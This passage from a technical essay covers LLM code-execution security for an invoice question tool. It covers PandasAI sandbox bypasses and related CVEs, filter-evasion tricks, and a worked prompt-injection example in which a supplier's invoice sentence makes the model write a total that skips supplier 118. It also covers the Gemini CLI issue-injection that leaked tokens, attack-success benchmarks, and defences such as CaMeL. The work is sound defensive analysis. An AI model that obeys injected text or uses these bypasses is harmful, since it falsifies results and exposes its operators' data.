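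In February 2026, GitLab's *CVE-2026-25481* (2026) reported a way around it. The function that checked literal values returned `False` for a bad value instead of raising an error, so the expression ran anyway. Expressions could also access attributes with double underscores. Langroid later had another flaw, CVE-2026-54769. The code evaluated expressions with an empty set of local names, but built-in functions such as `eval` and `open` were still available. As GitLab explains, Python looks up these functions through the global names and adds them there if they are missing.

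### The PandasAI case

PandasAI, an open-source library from Sinaptik AI, works much like the question tool, but its model can write SQL as well as Python.

The first flaws in PandasAI entered the public register in August 2023. One let an attacker run code through the function that takes the user's prompt (OSV's *GHSA-w832-v3c6-m6rg* (2023)). Another let an attacker run code through `_is_jailbreak`, part of the library's own defence (GitLab's *CVE-2023-39661* (2023)). The developers restricted what generated code could do, but the restrictions didn't cover the feature that produces synthetic data. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-446* (2026) explains that an attacker could put an English description of a program into a table, and PandasAI would have the model write that program and then run it. In the invoice system, a supplier could do the same through a description field.

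By 2024, PandasAI had restrictions on module imports, protections against jailbreaks and lists of what generated code could use. NVIDIA's red team encountered these safeguards while reviewing one of the company's analytics systems. CERT Coordination Center's *PandasAI interactive prompt function can be exploited to run arbitrary Python code* (2025) reports that the team bypassed all three. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* traces the main weakness to permitted libraries, through which a program could call functions in libraries that PandasAI did not permit.

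In one of NVIDIA's demonstrations, the generated program added an entry to PandasAI's list of permitted numpy attributes and then used that attribute. It could do this because the filter kept the list in an object that the program could reach. For this test, the team replaced the model with a few lines of code that always returned the hostile program, which showed that the filter would fail regardless of how an attacker persuaded a model to write it.

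The disclosure took more than seven months from NVIDIA's first report:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 April 2023 | An outside researcher publicly reports the original problem |
| 27 June 2024 | NVIDIA reports further problems to the maintainers |
| 16 July 2024 | The maintainers release a repair that stops NVIDIA's demonstration |
| 22 October 2024 | NVIDIA brings in the CERT Coordination Center, which helps researchers and software makers handle flaws |
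| 20 November 2024 | The maintainers confirm that the repair covers the first demonstration |
| 25 November 2024 | NVIDIA sends a new demonstration that still gets through |
| 28 January 2025 | The maintainers add a Docker sandbox to the code |
| 11 February 2025 | The flaw becomes public as CVE-2024-12366, affecting versions up to 2.4.3 |

The July repair stopped one program but left open the route that made it possible. The maintainers also introduced three security settings, "none", "standard" and "advanced". The sandbox, which ArslanSaleem (2025) proposed in January in *feat(sandbox): adding docker sandbox*, mattered more. PandasAI's *Privacy & Security* describes it as a container without network access and strongly recommends it for production systems and untrusted users. But developers have to install it as a separate package, start it themselves and pass it in with each question.

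A March 2026 report suggests that many PandasAI installations may have less protection than before. According to Eric-b (2026), in *Sinaptik AI PandasAI >= 3.0.0 Code Injection (CWE-94)*, version 3.0 replaced the syntax-tree checks with the sandbox but left the sandbox off by default. A developer who followed the defaults would run generated code with all of Python's built-in functions available. The flaw is registered as CVE-2026-4998, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4998* (2026) notes that the vendor did not respond to the report.

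Turning on the sandbox may not be enough either. Ka7arotto reports in *Arbitrary File Read in latest pandas-ai* that PandasAI extracts SQL queries from the generated Python and runs them on the host, outside the container. It uses DuckDB, a database engine that lets queries read local files by default. An attacker could therefore use SQL to read the server's files even when the Python runs inside the container. Ka7arotto suggests disabling DuckDB's access to local files or limiting it to one directory. In the question tool, the launcher should run all the model's code inside the sandbox, including any SQL in Python strings.

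### STELP, an allowlist that also works at run time

Shinde, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *STELP*, take the allowlist further. The researchers, from the US bank Capital One, borrowed the design of a *transpiler*, a program that translates source code into other source code. STELP handles a generated Python program in these steps:

1. It parses the program into a syntax tree.
2. It compares the tree with a "safe grammar", a configured subset of Python that also sets which functions, modules and outside tools the program may use.
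3. It goes through the tree element by element, carrying out each one with the controls switched on. For `x = 1 + 3`, it evaluates the addition and then records the value of `x`.
4. It sends calls to outside tools through a separate service, with time limits and automatic retries.
5. If it stops a program, another model turns the error into advice for the model that wrote it.

Checking during the run catches faults that are hard to see in a syntax tree, such as a loop that goes on too long. But part of a program may already have run when STELP stops it. In the researchers' example, a program calls two permitted tools, one of which writes to a database, before it reaches a forbidden line. This is acceptable for the question tool because its invoice file is read-only, but a program that sends emails could do lasting damage before it is stopped.

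The team built the safety test from HumanEval, a public set of 164 short programming exercises with solutions. They had Llama 3.3 insert twelve types of fault, from calls to `eval` to infinite loops, and people removed the unsuitable results. The other tests used a public collection of programs with known outputs.

| Test | Programs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking unsafe code | 470 | All blocked |
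| Allowing safe code | 164 | 98.1 per cent allowed |
| Same output as ordinary Python | 361 | All correct |
| Added delay, averaged over 30 runs | 262 | Median 0.19 ms, mean 4.93 ms, worst 520 ms |

The mean delay is far above the median because a few programs slowed down a lot. For most questions about invoices, nobody would notice the difference.

The safety figures are less impressive than they look. The researchers gave STELP the minimum permissions that the safe test programs needed, then tuned the configuration slightly. A company can't fit permissions this way to questions that its employees have not yet asked. The exercises also need no files, network or tables, so refusing access to all of these broke none of them. The researchers also chose the 361 programs in the correctness test because they were compatible with the configuration.

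In the safety test, Llama was told to insert damaging code but was not asked to disguise it, so the test included no deliberate attempts to get past STELP. In 311 of the 470 cases, STELP stopped the program for calling a function that was not on the list of allowed functions. Another 30 "blocks" were ordinary run-time errors, such as division by zero, which normal Python would also have raised. The configuration also permits the standard module `random`, which imports `os` for its own use. An attacker would first try to reach `os` through `random`, and the dataset doesn't show whether STELP prevents this.

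The limits can also stop harmless programs. The test configuration stops a program after 200 milliseconds. To find repeated amounts among 2,000 invoices, the model might write a program that compares every pair, which takes almost two million comparisons and would almost certainly run out of time. A faster program would first group the invoices by supplier and amount, and STELP's advice can help the model write it. In tests on the unsafe programs, the model used this advice to repair 90.2 per cent of them in fewer than two retries. The advice would also help an attacker who steers the model, because each refusal identifies the rule to get around.

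### How much scanners and second models miss

A *static scanner* looks for known bad patterns in a program without running it. Shinde and colleagues ran CodeShield, Meta's scanner for generated code, on the same 634 programs. It blocked 68 per cent of the unsafe programs, missing about 150, and allowed 93 per cent of the safe ones, blocking about a dozen.

These figures are only a rough guide. The comparison favours STELP because Shinde and colleagues had configured it with these same programs. They also list CodeShield as covering only two of the twelve fault types. Those two types account for 80 of the unsafe programs, and the paper does not explain how CodeShield blocked about 320.

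If employees asked 1,000 honest questions a month, a scanner that stops 7 per cent of safe programs would refuse about 70 of them. If each hostile program had an independent 32 per cent chance of getting through, an attacker would have a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in six attempts. A capable attacker would do better, because CodeShield is open source and anyone can test a program against it beforehand.

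The launcher can also have a second model check whether a program is safe. This reviewer may detect problems that no list covers, such as a program that reads every supplier's bank details to answer a question about one supplier's prices. But the reviewer is also vulnerable to prompt injection, since the program could contain a false comment that the security team has approved the code. The launcher can remove comments by parsing the program and printing it again from its syntax tree, but strings and variable names remain. The reviewer may also miss one bad line in a long program if it gives a single verdict on the whole program. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe this weakness in classifiers that judge a whole prompt at once, where an attacker can hide a forbidden request behind a permitted one.

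PandasAI's *Introduction to the Advanced Security Agent* describes a layer, still in beta, that judges whether a user's query could produce malicious code. NVIDIA considers that the layer can be bypassed but gives no rate of missed attacks or false alarms. Without such figures, it is better to use a second model to alert a person than to let it decide whether a program runs, and its approval should never relax any other limit.

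### An interpreter with only safe operations

Another approach is to build an interpreter without the dangerous abilities that these checks try to remove. Pydantic's Monty runs a subset of Python but shares no objects with the standard interpreter, so a program can't use an object's attributes to reach the rest of the machine. According to Pydantic's *Monty*, a program in Monty has no file system, environment variables or network of its own. To act on anything outside, it must call a function that the host application has supplied. The question tool could supply only a function called `get_invoices`, and the program could then do nothing but arithmetic on the result.

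Pydantic offered $5,000 to anyone who could break out of Monty, its interpreter, and read a secret. Hewitt (2026) reports in *Hack Monty* that the company received almost 1.5 million requests from about 650 addresses, and that someone succeeded in under 48 hours. The attack exploited a memory error in the interpreter rather than following links between Python objects. Monty is written in Rust, a language designed to prevent such errors, but Rust lets programmers mark blocks as `unsafe`, where the compiler checks less, and Monty had a few. While the interpreter sorted a list, an attacker could make it free the list's memory as if the list were no longer in use. The attacker's data then filled that memory, and the interpreter still treated it as a list.

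Pydantic fixed the fault and ran a second round from the end of May 2026, in which nobody escaped. By August, when the third round began, the company had moved the interpreter into a separate process, so a crash no longer brings down the application. Pydantic's *Hack Monty Round 3 & Round 2 results* also describes a version that runs on another machine, so an attacker who escapes reaches only that machine. The developer Simon Willison had Claude Code examine a release and found that the limits on time, memory and recursion appeared to work as advertised. Version 1.7.0, released in November 2026, is labelled "production/stable" (Pydantic (2026)).

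The usual argument against starting a container for every question is that it is slow. Pydantic reports that creating a sandbox and running ten commands takes 1.2 milliseconds with Monty and about 900 milliseconds with Docker on the same machine. The test setup favors Monty, which takes a ready process from a pool and keeps its state between commands, while Docker starts from scratch and repeats the earlier commands each time.

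### Containment or a narrow language

After the PandasAI case, NVIDIA's red team concluded that "containment is the only scalable solution". It considers filters a useful extra layer but expects a determined attacker to get past them. The record supports this view for programs that use pandas. Pandas is a large library that was not designed to withstand hostile callers, and each new release can add another way past a filter, which the filter's author has to find before an attacker does.

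Pydantic, by contrast, argues that many agents don't need a whole computer with a shell and arbitrary packages. NVIDIA and Pydantic both have products to promote, but their positions conflict less than they seem to. NVIDIA advises developers to prefer a fixed list of functions and to sandbox dynamic code only where it is necessary, and Pydantic ended up putting its narrow interpreter in a separate process.

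If the company can do without general-purpose libraries, a narrow language gives the stronger guarantee, because it has no dangerous operations and its evaluator can be short enough to review. The evaluator for the JSON query language above might need a few hundred lines. Monty is far larger, and its memory error shows why an interpreter of that size should also run inside a sandbox. If the company needs pandas, it should use the checks to catch accidents and rely on the sandbox for security. Neither approach detects a program that does harm using only permitted operations, such as one that quietly rounds every total.

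For the question tool, the company could start with the JSON queries and record the questions that those queries can't answer. When the same kind of question keeps coming up, a programmer can add an operation for it. Even the trend line may not need unrestricted Python, since the launcher could pass the result of a query to a charting script that someone has already reviewed.

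## How prompt injection steers code that passes every check

With one sentence on an invoice, a supplier can get the model to write a program that harms the company using only permitted operations.

### Why a data channel does not bind the model

A data channel protects the totals script because Python parses `totals.py` before it opens the invoice file, so nothing in a supplier's text can add a line to the program. A language model doesn't separate instructions from data in this way. It receives the developer's instructions, the employee's question and the sample invoices as one sequence of tokens, and any of these can influence any token it writes afterwards.

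In the question tool, the model writes the program after reading text from suppliers. A sentence in that text may already have changed what the program will do with `invoices.json` by the time the launcher mounts the file read-only.

Developers try to give models something like a grammar for separating instructions from other text. Special tokens mark where the developer's instructions end and other text begins, and training teaches the model to rank those instructions above anything in a document. This helps, but the markers are part of the same sequence as everything else, and the ranking is only a learned tendency. The wording of a string in a data file cannot make Python treat it as a line of the program, but a model may treat text in a document as the developer's instructions, and the wording affects how likely that is.

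*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examines four widely used agent programs, including one built with security as its main goal. All four put trusted and untrusted data into one shared context for the model. Agents of this kind usually keep their security guidance in text files that the model reads with its other input. Only the model applies that guidance, so text that arrives later can override it. An operating system, by contrast, enforces the separation between programs' memory instead of relying on the programs to respect it.

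### One sentence on an invoice

Suppose an employee asks the question tool, "What did we spend in the last two weeks of September?" The prompt contains the question, a list of the columns and five sample records that show the format. One record comes from supplier 118, which has been raising its prices and would prefer that nobody noticed how much it bills. Its description field mentions printer paper and then adds a sentence, addressed to any software that sums invoices, to the effect that supplier 118 is settled separately and should not be counted. The model follows it and writes this program:

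```
import json

with open("/in/invoices.json", encoding="utf-8") as f:
    invoices = json.load(f)

total = 0
for invoice in invoices:
    if invoice["supplier"] == 118:
        continue
    if "2026-09-17" <= invoice["date"] <= "2026-09-30":
        total += invoice["amount"]

with open("/out/answer.json", "w", encoding="utf-8") as f:
    json.dump({"cents": total}, f)
```

If the invoices for those two weeks come to 42,000.00 and supplier 118 billed 4,800.00 of that, the employee sees 37,200.00. The earlier checks all let this happen:

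| Check | Why the steered program passes |
|---|---|
| Keeping values out of the source text | The launcher pasted nothing into the program; the model wrote the extra lines itself |
| Validating the fields | The description is ordinary text within the length limit, and 118 is a real supplier number |
| Read-only mount | The program reads the file and never tries to change it |
| Hashes and repeat runs | Every hash matches the log, and a second run gives the same wrong total |
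| Allowlist over the syntax tree | The list has to include loops, comparisons and additions, and the program opens only the two permitted paths |
| Limits and checks during the run | The program finishes in well under a second and writes about 20 bytes |
| Sandbox without a network | The program needs no network |
| Static scanner | Skipping a record matches no known bad pattern |
| Second model as reviewer | It may notice the exclusion if it sees the question, but the invoice's sentence may persuade it too |

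If the employee had asked what the company spent in those two weeks excluding supplier 118, the same program would have been correct. So a checker that is given only the program can't reject it without also rejecting a correct answer to a reasonable question. To find the fault, someone has to compare the program with what the employee wanted, and the employee's one-line question leaves a lot unstated. Companies do exclude suppliers from totals for good reasons, such as a disputed bill.

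A narrower language doesn't help much here, because the exclusion would be another valid filter in the JSON query language. An employee would be more likely to spot it there than in Python, though. A supplier can't do this to the totals script, because its author finished it before any invoice arrived.

### The Gemini CLI case

In December 2025, Aikido Security, a company that sells tools for finding software flaws, published a real example of an attack that succeeded even though the data channel worked. Daelman's *PromptPwnd* describes how the developers of Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, used the assistant to sort the issues filed on their GitHub project. Issues are bug reports or requests, and outsiders can file them on a public project.

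The workflow passed each issue's title and text through environment variables, as GitHub recommends. This blocked command injection, but the workflow then included the same text in the model's prompt, where the variables gave no protection.

The model could run four shell commands, one to print text and three to view, edit and comment on issues. It also had access to a key for the Gemini service, a Google Cloud access token, and a GitHub token that could read and change issues and pull requests. Aikido's researchers filed an issue that began as a bug report and continued with text made to look like the project's own instructions. The model followed that text and used the permitted edit command to write the Gemini key and the GitHub token into the issue. On a public project, any visitor could have read them.

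The researchers ran the test on a private copy of the project with test credentials, so they exposed no real secret. The test showed that the route worked, but it did not establish whether anyone had used it. Google repaired the workflow within four days of the report. Daelman does not describe the change. He recommends giving the model fewer tools, keeping untrusted text out of prompts where possible, treating model output as untrusted code, and restricting which IP addresses can use a GitHub token.

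Giving the model fewer tools would have helped most in this case. The model used only the few commands it was allowed, but one of them edited issues, which let it publish any text. To sort issues, the model only had to pick a label, and ordinary code could have checked that label against a fixed list and applied it. Validating the incoming text would have helped less, because a bug report has to be free text.

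Daelman found the same pattern in workflows at at least five Fortune 500 companies. By default, two similar assistants, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, run only for people who already have permission to change the project, but a setting removes that protection. According to CyberScoop's *More evidence your AI agents can be turned against you*, Daelman traces the problem to the core architecture of most models rather than a fault in Gemini.

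*Takedown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) analysed eight coding agents and found that every one gave outsiders at least one route for prompt injection. In five agents, the researchers ran commands of their choice, and in four they could steal data from anywhere on the machine, all without the user approving anything. These attacks also needed other flaws, such as weak rules about which files a tool may open. Developers can fix those flaws like ordinary bugs, but a steered program can still do harm within its permissions.

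### What harm remains

False results are probably the easiest harm to cause. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) reports tests of web-browsing agents against attackers who could revise their text up to 64 times. Against Claude Sonnet 5, attacks that only had to change the agent's answer succeeded on 40.57 per cent of tasks, while attacks that had to change something in the application succeeded on 7.90 per cent. For GPT-5.5, the rates were 81.43 and 28.52 per cent. A changed answer is also hard to notice. The question tool's final response is a single number, and Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out that users tend to see only an agent's final response, so an attack can stay hidden if that response looks normal.

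A steered program can also disclose data through an output it is allowed to use. The result file in the invoice run can hold up to 10,000 bytes, enough for about a hundred complete invoice records. This does little harm if only the employee who asked sees the result and that employee is allowed to read all the invoices. The risk is greater if the company forwards answers to suppliers or shows them on a shared page.

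Filtering the output can help protect secrets that the launcher knows in advance. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), output filtering let nothing through in 15,000 attacks, while every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, the strongest after 247 to 277 rounds. The attackers typed their attacks directly instead of placing them in a document. A filter can search for a known password, but not for a secret that has no fixed wording, such as the price a competitor charges for paper.

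Tools that act on the outside world add a further risk. Suppose the launcher gives programs a function that emails a supplier about an unclear invoice. A steered program could use it to send one supplier's prices to another, or to email all several hundred suppliers at once. Checking each call separately may miss harm that comes from several calls combined. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of listing the files in a directory, encrypting them and deleting the originals, which are each routine administrative steps but together amount to ransomware.

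The remaining harm is wasted time and money. A supplier's text could lead the model to write a program that always runs until the launcher stops it at the ten-second limit, leaving the employee without an answer. If the launcher automatically asks the model for a new program after each failure, the company pays for every attempt, so the launcher needs to limit retries as well as running time.

### How often attacks succeed

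Published success rates for prompt injection attacks for 2026 range from zero to more than 90 per cent. The models differ, but much of the variation comes from how hard the attacker tries. Some tests replay attacks that people wrote earlier, while others use an *adaptive* attacker, which sees what the model did and revises its text.

The best models now resist replayed attacks very well. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, which reports the company's tests of the model, includes a benchmark run by the security firm Gray Swan. It has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan picked from public competitions because they worked on several models. Attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1 per cent of cases with one attempt and 1.0 per cent with fifteen. With fifteen attempts, they succeeded in 9.2 per cent of cases against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from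 another developer, and in 24 to 53 per cent against most others.

In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol had a failure rate of about 0.05 per cent when the attack came through the chat and 3.77 per cent when it came through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The newer GPT-6 Sol failed against 2.87 per cent of these indirect attacks, according to Cross (2026) in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. An invoice is outside content, so the rates for indirect attacks are the relevant ones for the question tool.

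Adaptive attacks succeed much more often than fixed ones. In the *BrowseSafe++* tests, the original attacks succeeded on between 0.49 and 4.00 per cent of tasks, depending on the model. After revision, they succeeded on 30.66 per cent for Sonnet 5, 65.23 per cent for GPT-5.5 and at least 78.81 per cent for the other five models. Adaptive attacks also succeed more often against added defences. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares several such defences on a small open model, Qwen3-4B. The success rate of the best attack, averaged over the defences, rose from 21.7 per cent with fixed attacks to 41.8 per cent with adaptive ones.

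Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind automated the attacks using sixteen AI agents. The agents worked in eight teams, shared notes on what had worked, and could query the target model up to 320 times in each of 100 scenarios. Their goals were harmless actions unrelated to the user's request. In one scenario, the user was booking a tutoring session and the attacker wanted the model to record a blood pressure reading. The researchers chose such goals because a model may refuse a plainly malicious action on security grounds even when it has accepted the injected instruction as genuine.

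The strongest attacker in these tests was Gemini 4 Argon. When it attacked another copy of itself, that copy resisted in 87 per cent of scenarios over the first 150 queries and in 66 per cent over the full budget. Three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash, each resisted in only 1 per cent. Google's defences outside the model were switched off, so a finished Gemini product may do better. When weaker Gemini models attacked Argon, they did not break it in any scenario within 150 queries, so a test that uses only weak attackers can make a model look completely resistant when a stronger attacker could break it.

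Anthropic reports a similar effect. Gray Swan trained an attacker on 40 coding scenarios, using earlier Claude models as targets, and then built a stronger version by training it longer on more varied attacks. Each attacker made 200 attempts per scenario. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded when the models reasoned before answering. The *probes* in the last column are a separate safeguard that checks incoming text for signs of an injected instruction.

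| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Opus 5 looked more than three times as robust as Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker, but did considerably worse against the stronger one. A safety classifier for cybersecurity diverted about 64 per cent of Fable 5.1's requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The attacks that succeeded in the stronger test all came through Opus 4.8, with none among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. But a company using the product also gets the diversion, so the combined rate for both models is the one that matters to it.

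### How much a low rate is worth

The case for optimism is that attack success rates have fallen quickly and the hardest tests are artificial. In the July 2026 system card for Opus 5, Anthropic reported that attacks on browser agents succeeded in 3.70 per cent of attempts, down from 31.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. With the company's strongest safeguards switched on, none succeeded in 129 scenarios, a result The Decoder covered under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Anthropic also points out that a real attacker usually doesn't know the target system and risks detection with each attempt. Both points apply to the invoice system, since Supplier 118 never sees the question tool's answers and a supplier who sends 200 unusual invoices in a week will attract attention.

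Progress has not been steady, though. In the same browser test, attacks on Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards succeeded in 29.7 per cent of attempts. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticises Anthropic for reporting that model's weaker resistance quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. The zero success rate also depends on safeguards in Anthropic's own products, which a company that calls the model from its own launcher may not have.

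Even at a success rate of 0.1 per cent, an attacker who sends the same invoice to 1,000 companies would succeed about once on average, at almost no cost per attempt. Attackers can also buy access to the same commercial model, build a rough copy of the question tool and revise the sentence until it works, then send a single invoice that looks unremarkable. The copy will not match exactly, but Gray Swan's attackers practised on older models and still succeeded against newer ones.

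The low rates may also be a poor guide to steered totals. Gray Swan's benchmark covers irreversible harm, such as stolen data, deleted files and unwanted payments, and instructions to cause such harm are suspicious. Leaving a supplier out of a sum looks like bookkeeping, so in this respect it is closer to the harmless goals that Kurakin and colleagues used, and to the changed answers in *BrowseSafe++*, where attackers did much better.

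Rules enforced outside the model seem to resist adapted attacks better than defences inside it, at least for actions. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test of Progent, which checks an agent's tool calls against a policy. An attack adapted to Progent succeeded in 2.6 per cent of cases, compared with 4.2 per cent for the standard attack, so adapting the attack did not raise its success rate. The test used one handmade attack, and the paper presents the contrast with defences inside the model only as suggestive. Such a policy could have stopped Gemini CLI from editing issues, but it would not have stopped the program that skips supplier 118, because that program takes no forbidden action.

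Google, which sells such agents, doesn't expect a final fix for prompt injection. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that it is not a problem one solves and then leaves behind. According to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, but developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. A commenter on the post objected that the paper behind the impossibility claim concerns a different attack, and that a future kind of model might keep instructions and data apart. Such a model may be possible, but a company building the question tool today has to work with models that read both in one stream.

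A parameterised query keeps O'Brien's apostrophe out of the SQL grammar every time, no matter how many names an attacker tries. For a model, we can only measure a success rate against the attacks that people have tried so far. The company should still choose a model with a good record, because that will defeat most of the crude attempts. But it should use the question tool only for answers that someone will investigate before acting on them, unless it can keep supplier text away from the model until the program is finished.

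## Having the program written before untrusted text is read

Supplier 118's sentence changed the September total because the model read it before writing the program. If the launcher keeps all invoice text out of the prompt, the model writes the program without seeing the sentence. The finished program still reads the sentence when it runs, but Python treats it as a string. To write a program that adds up amounts, the model needs to know the fields' names and formats but not their contents.

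### The September question again

An employee asks once more, "What did we spend in the last two weeks of September?" This time the launcher:

1. sends the model the question and a description of the data that the company wrote in advance, and nothing else;
2. checks the program that comes back and stores a copy with its hash;
3. writes the invoice records to the read-only file;
4. runs the program on that file in the sandbox;
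5. shows the result to the employee, not to the model.

The description can be short:

```
/in/invoices.json: a list of records with these fields
supplier     whole number, from the company's supplier list
date         text, YYYY-MM-DD
amount       whole number of cents, negative for a credit note
description  text of up to 200 characters, written by the supplier
```

The prompt doesn't mention supplier 118, so the model has no reason to leave it out, and the employee sees 42,000.00 instead of 37,200.00. The launcher could also write the file the night before, as long as the model reads none of it before finishing the program.

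The model can write code that uses the descriptions without seeing any of them. To answer "How much did we pay for printer paper?", the program can search each description for "printer paper". Supplier 118 could change whether its own amounts are counted by adding those words to its invoices or leaving them out, but it could not affect any other supplier's amounts. For a question about Hartmann, the program needs a supplier number, which it can look up at run time in a second read-only file made from the company's own supplier list.

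*Metadata-Driven AI* (2026) describes the same arrangement for data analysis in general, mainly for reasons of privacy and cost, and calls the separation the "inference boundary". The system keeps the finished formula so that it can run again on new data without the model. Storing programs would help the question tool too. If someone asks for the same figure every month, a programmer can review the program once and then it can be reused as a fixed script.

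### Fixed plans and a second model

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. Several of their patterns apply it less strictly than the menu of prepared actions does.

In *plan-then-execute*, the model commits to a list of actions before it reads any outside data. For example, an assistant told to send today's schedule to the user's boss plans to read the calendar and then send an email to a fixed address. A hostile calendar entry can change the body of the email, but it can't add a third action or change the recipient. Many agents instead choose each step after reading the result of the last one, so hostile text in any result can influence what they do next. Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, also recommend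 giving each step only the tool it needs, so that a step that does arithmetic can't send email. They favour letting the planner revise a plan that fails. This makes the agent more useful, but it puts untrusted text back in the prompt if the planner reads the failed step's output before revising.

Some tasks depend on what the untrusted text means. For these, Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023) proposed using two models. A *privileged* model talks to the user and can call tools, but never sees untrusted text. A *quarantined* model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, passes values between them. If the user asks for a summary of their latest email, the privileged model requests the email, and the controller stores it as `$VAR1`. The privileged model then asks for a summary of `$VAR1`, which the controller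 obtains from the quarantined model and stores as `$VAR2`. Finally, the privileged model asks the controller to display `$VAR2`. The privileged model handles only these names, not the text they stand for, unless the quarantined model's reply is one of a fixed set of categories, as in Jacob and colleagues' designs.

*Code-then-execute* replaces the list of actions with a program, which can call tools and also call a quarantined model. The September question doesn't need the second model. "How much did we spend on repairs?" might, because an invoice for a repair may say only "new seal fitted to pump". The privileged model could then write:

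```
total = 0
for invoice in invoices:
    kind = classify(invoice["description"], ["repair", "other"])
    if kind == "repair":
        total += invoice["amount"]
```

Here `classify` gives one description to the quarantined model and accepts only one of the two words in reply. The sandbox has no network access, so the launcher makes the call for the program. Each invoice gets its own call, so a hostile invoice can affect only its own classification, but a full file takes 2,000 calls.

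*Context minimisation* deals with hostile text in the user's own request. In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' example, a customer asks a chatbot for a quote on a car and adds text meant to obtain a large discount. The system turns the request into a database query, then deletes the request from the model's context before the model writes the reply. The customer's words can influence which cars the query finds, but not how the model presents the price.

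### A database agent that no longer sees its results

One of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' case studies closely resembles the question tool. The agent answers questions such as which of two products has the better sales outlook by writing SQL queries and then Python to analyse and chart the results. In the ordinary version, the model reads the results, decides whether they answer the question and writes another query if they don't, so anyone who can put text into the database can steer the next query. In the safer version, only generated code handles the results, so text in the database can't influence any model.

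The agent can still write a query and analyse or plot the results, but the model can no longer judge whether the data was sufficient. Suppose the accounts department is behind, and the invoice file contains nothing after 20 September. A model that saw the records might notice the gap, but a program written in advance adds up whatever is there. The company can partly make up for this by having every program report how many records it used and their first and last dates. An employee who reads "28,500.00 from 19 invoices dated 17 to 20 September" can see that later invoices are missing.

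The case study also considers having the user approve every transfer of data to the model, but rejects this as impractical because every question and every attempt adds more approvals. In the safer version, an attacker can still attack through the question itself, and the Python still needs a sandbox.

### How CaMeL tracks values

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind identified a gap in the two-model pattern in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to find the address in the notes. If an attacker has added text to the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address, and the assistant will send the document there while still following the plan.

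Their system, CaMeL, closes this gap by tracking where each value came from. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the privileged model writes its plan in a restricted form of Python, and a custom interpreter runs it element by element, as STELP does. The interpreter also gives every value labels, which CaMeL calls capabilities. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT* that these labels record the value's sources and who may read it. A value computed from others inherits their sources, so an address extracted from an email counts as coming from that email.

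Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a *policy*, which is a Python function. It takes the tool, its arguments and their labels, and either allows the call or refuses it with a reason. For example, a policy might always allow reading the latest email, but ask the user before sending an email to an untrusted recipient.

Suppose the question tool could email suppliers about unclear invoices. One policy could require that the address come from the company's supplier list, not from the invoice. Another could block any message containing a price that its recipient isn't allowed to see. Both policies would apply to every program the model writes, without anyone inspecting it first.

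Willison also points out that reading is easier than planning, so a smaller model running on the company's own computers could do the reading. The provider of the privileged model would then never see an invoice. However, someone has to write and update the policies, and users who must approve many actions may end up approving everything.

### Security and usefulness in tests

Researchers usually test CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker goals in simulated office, messaging, banking and travel systems. Teams other than CaMeL's developers have repeated the test several times in 2026, with similar results for security but very different results for usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports running an adapted version of the released code on the whole benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with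 59 for the paper's own system.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran only the banking tasks, three times each, and show how much of the loss comes from the policies:

| Model | Policies | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks in completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
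| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

Many banking tasks require the agent to act on something it has just read, such as paying a bill using details from a file. A policy that refuses payments based on untrusted text makes these tasks impossible. Answering the September question only requires reading records and returning a number, so policies on outgoing actions would rarely block it, and the question tool would probably lose less usefulness than a banking agent.

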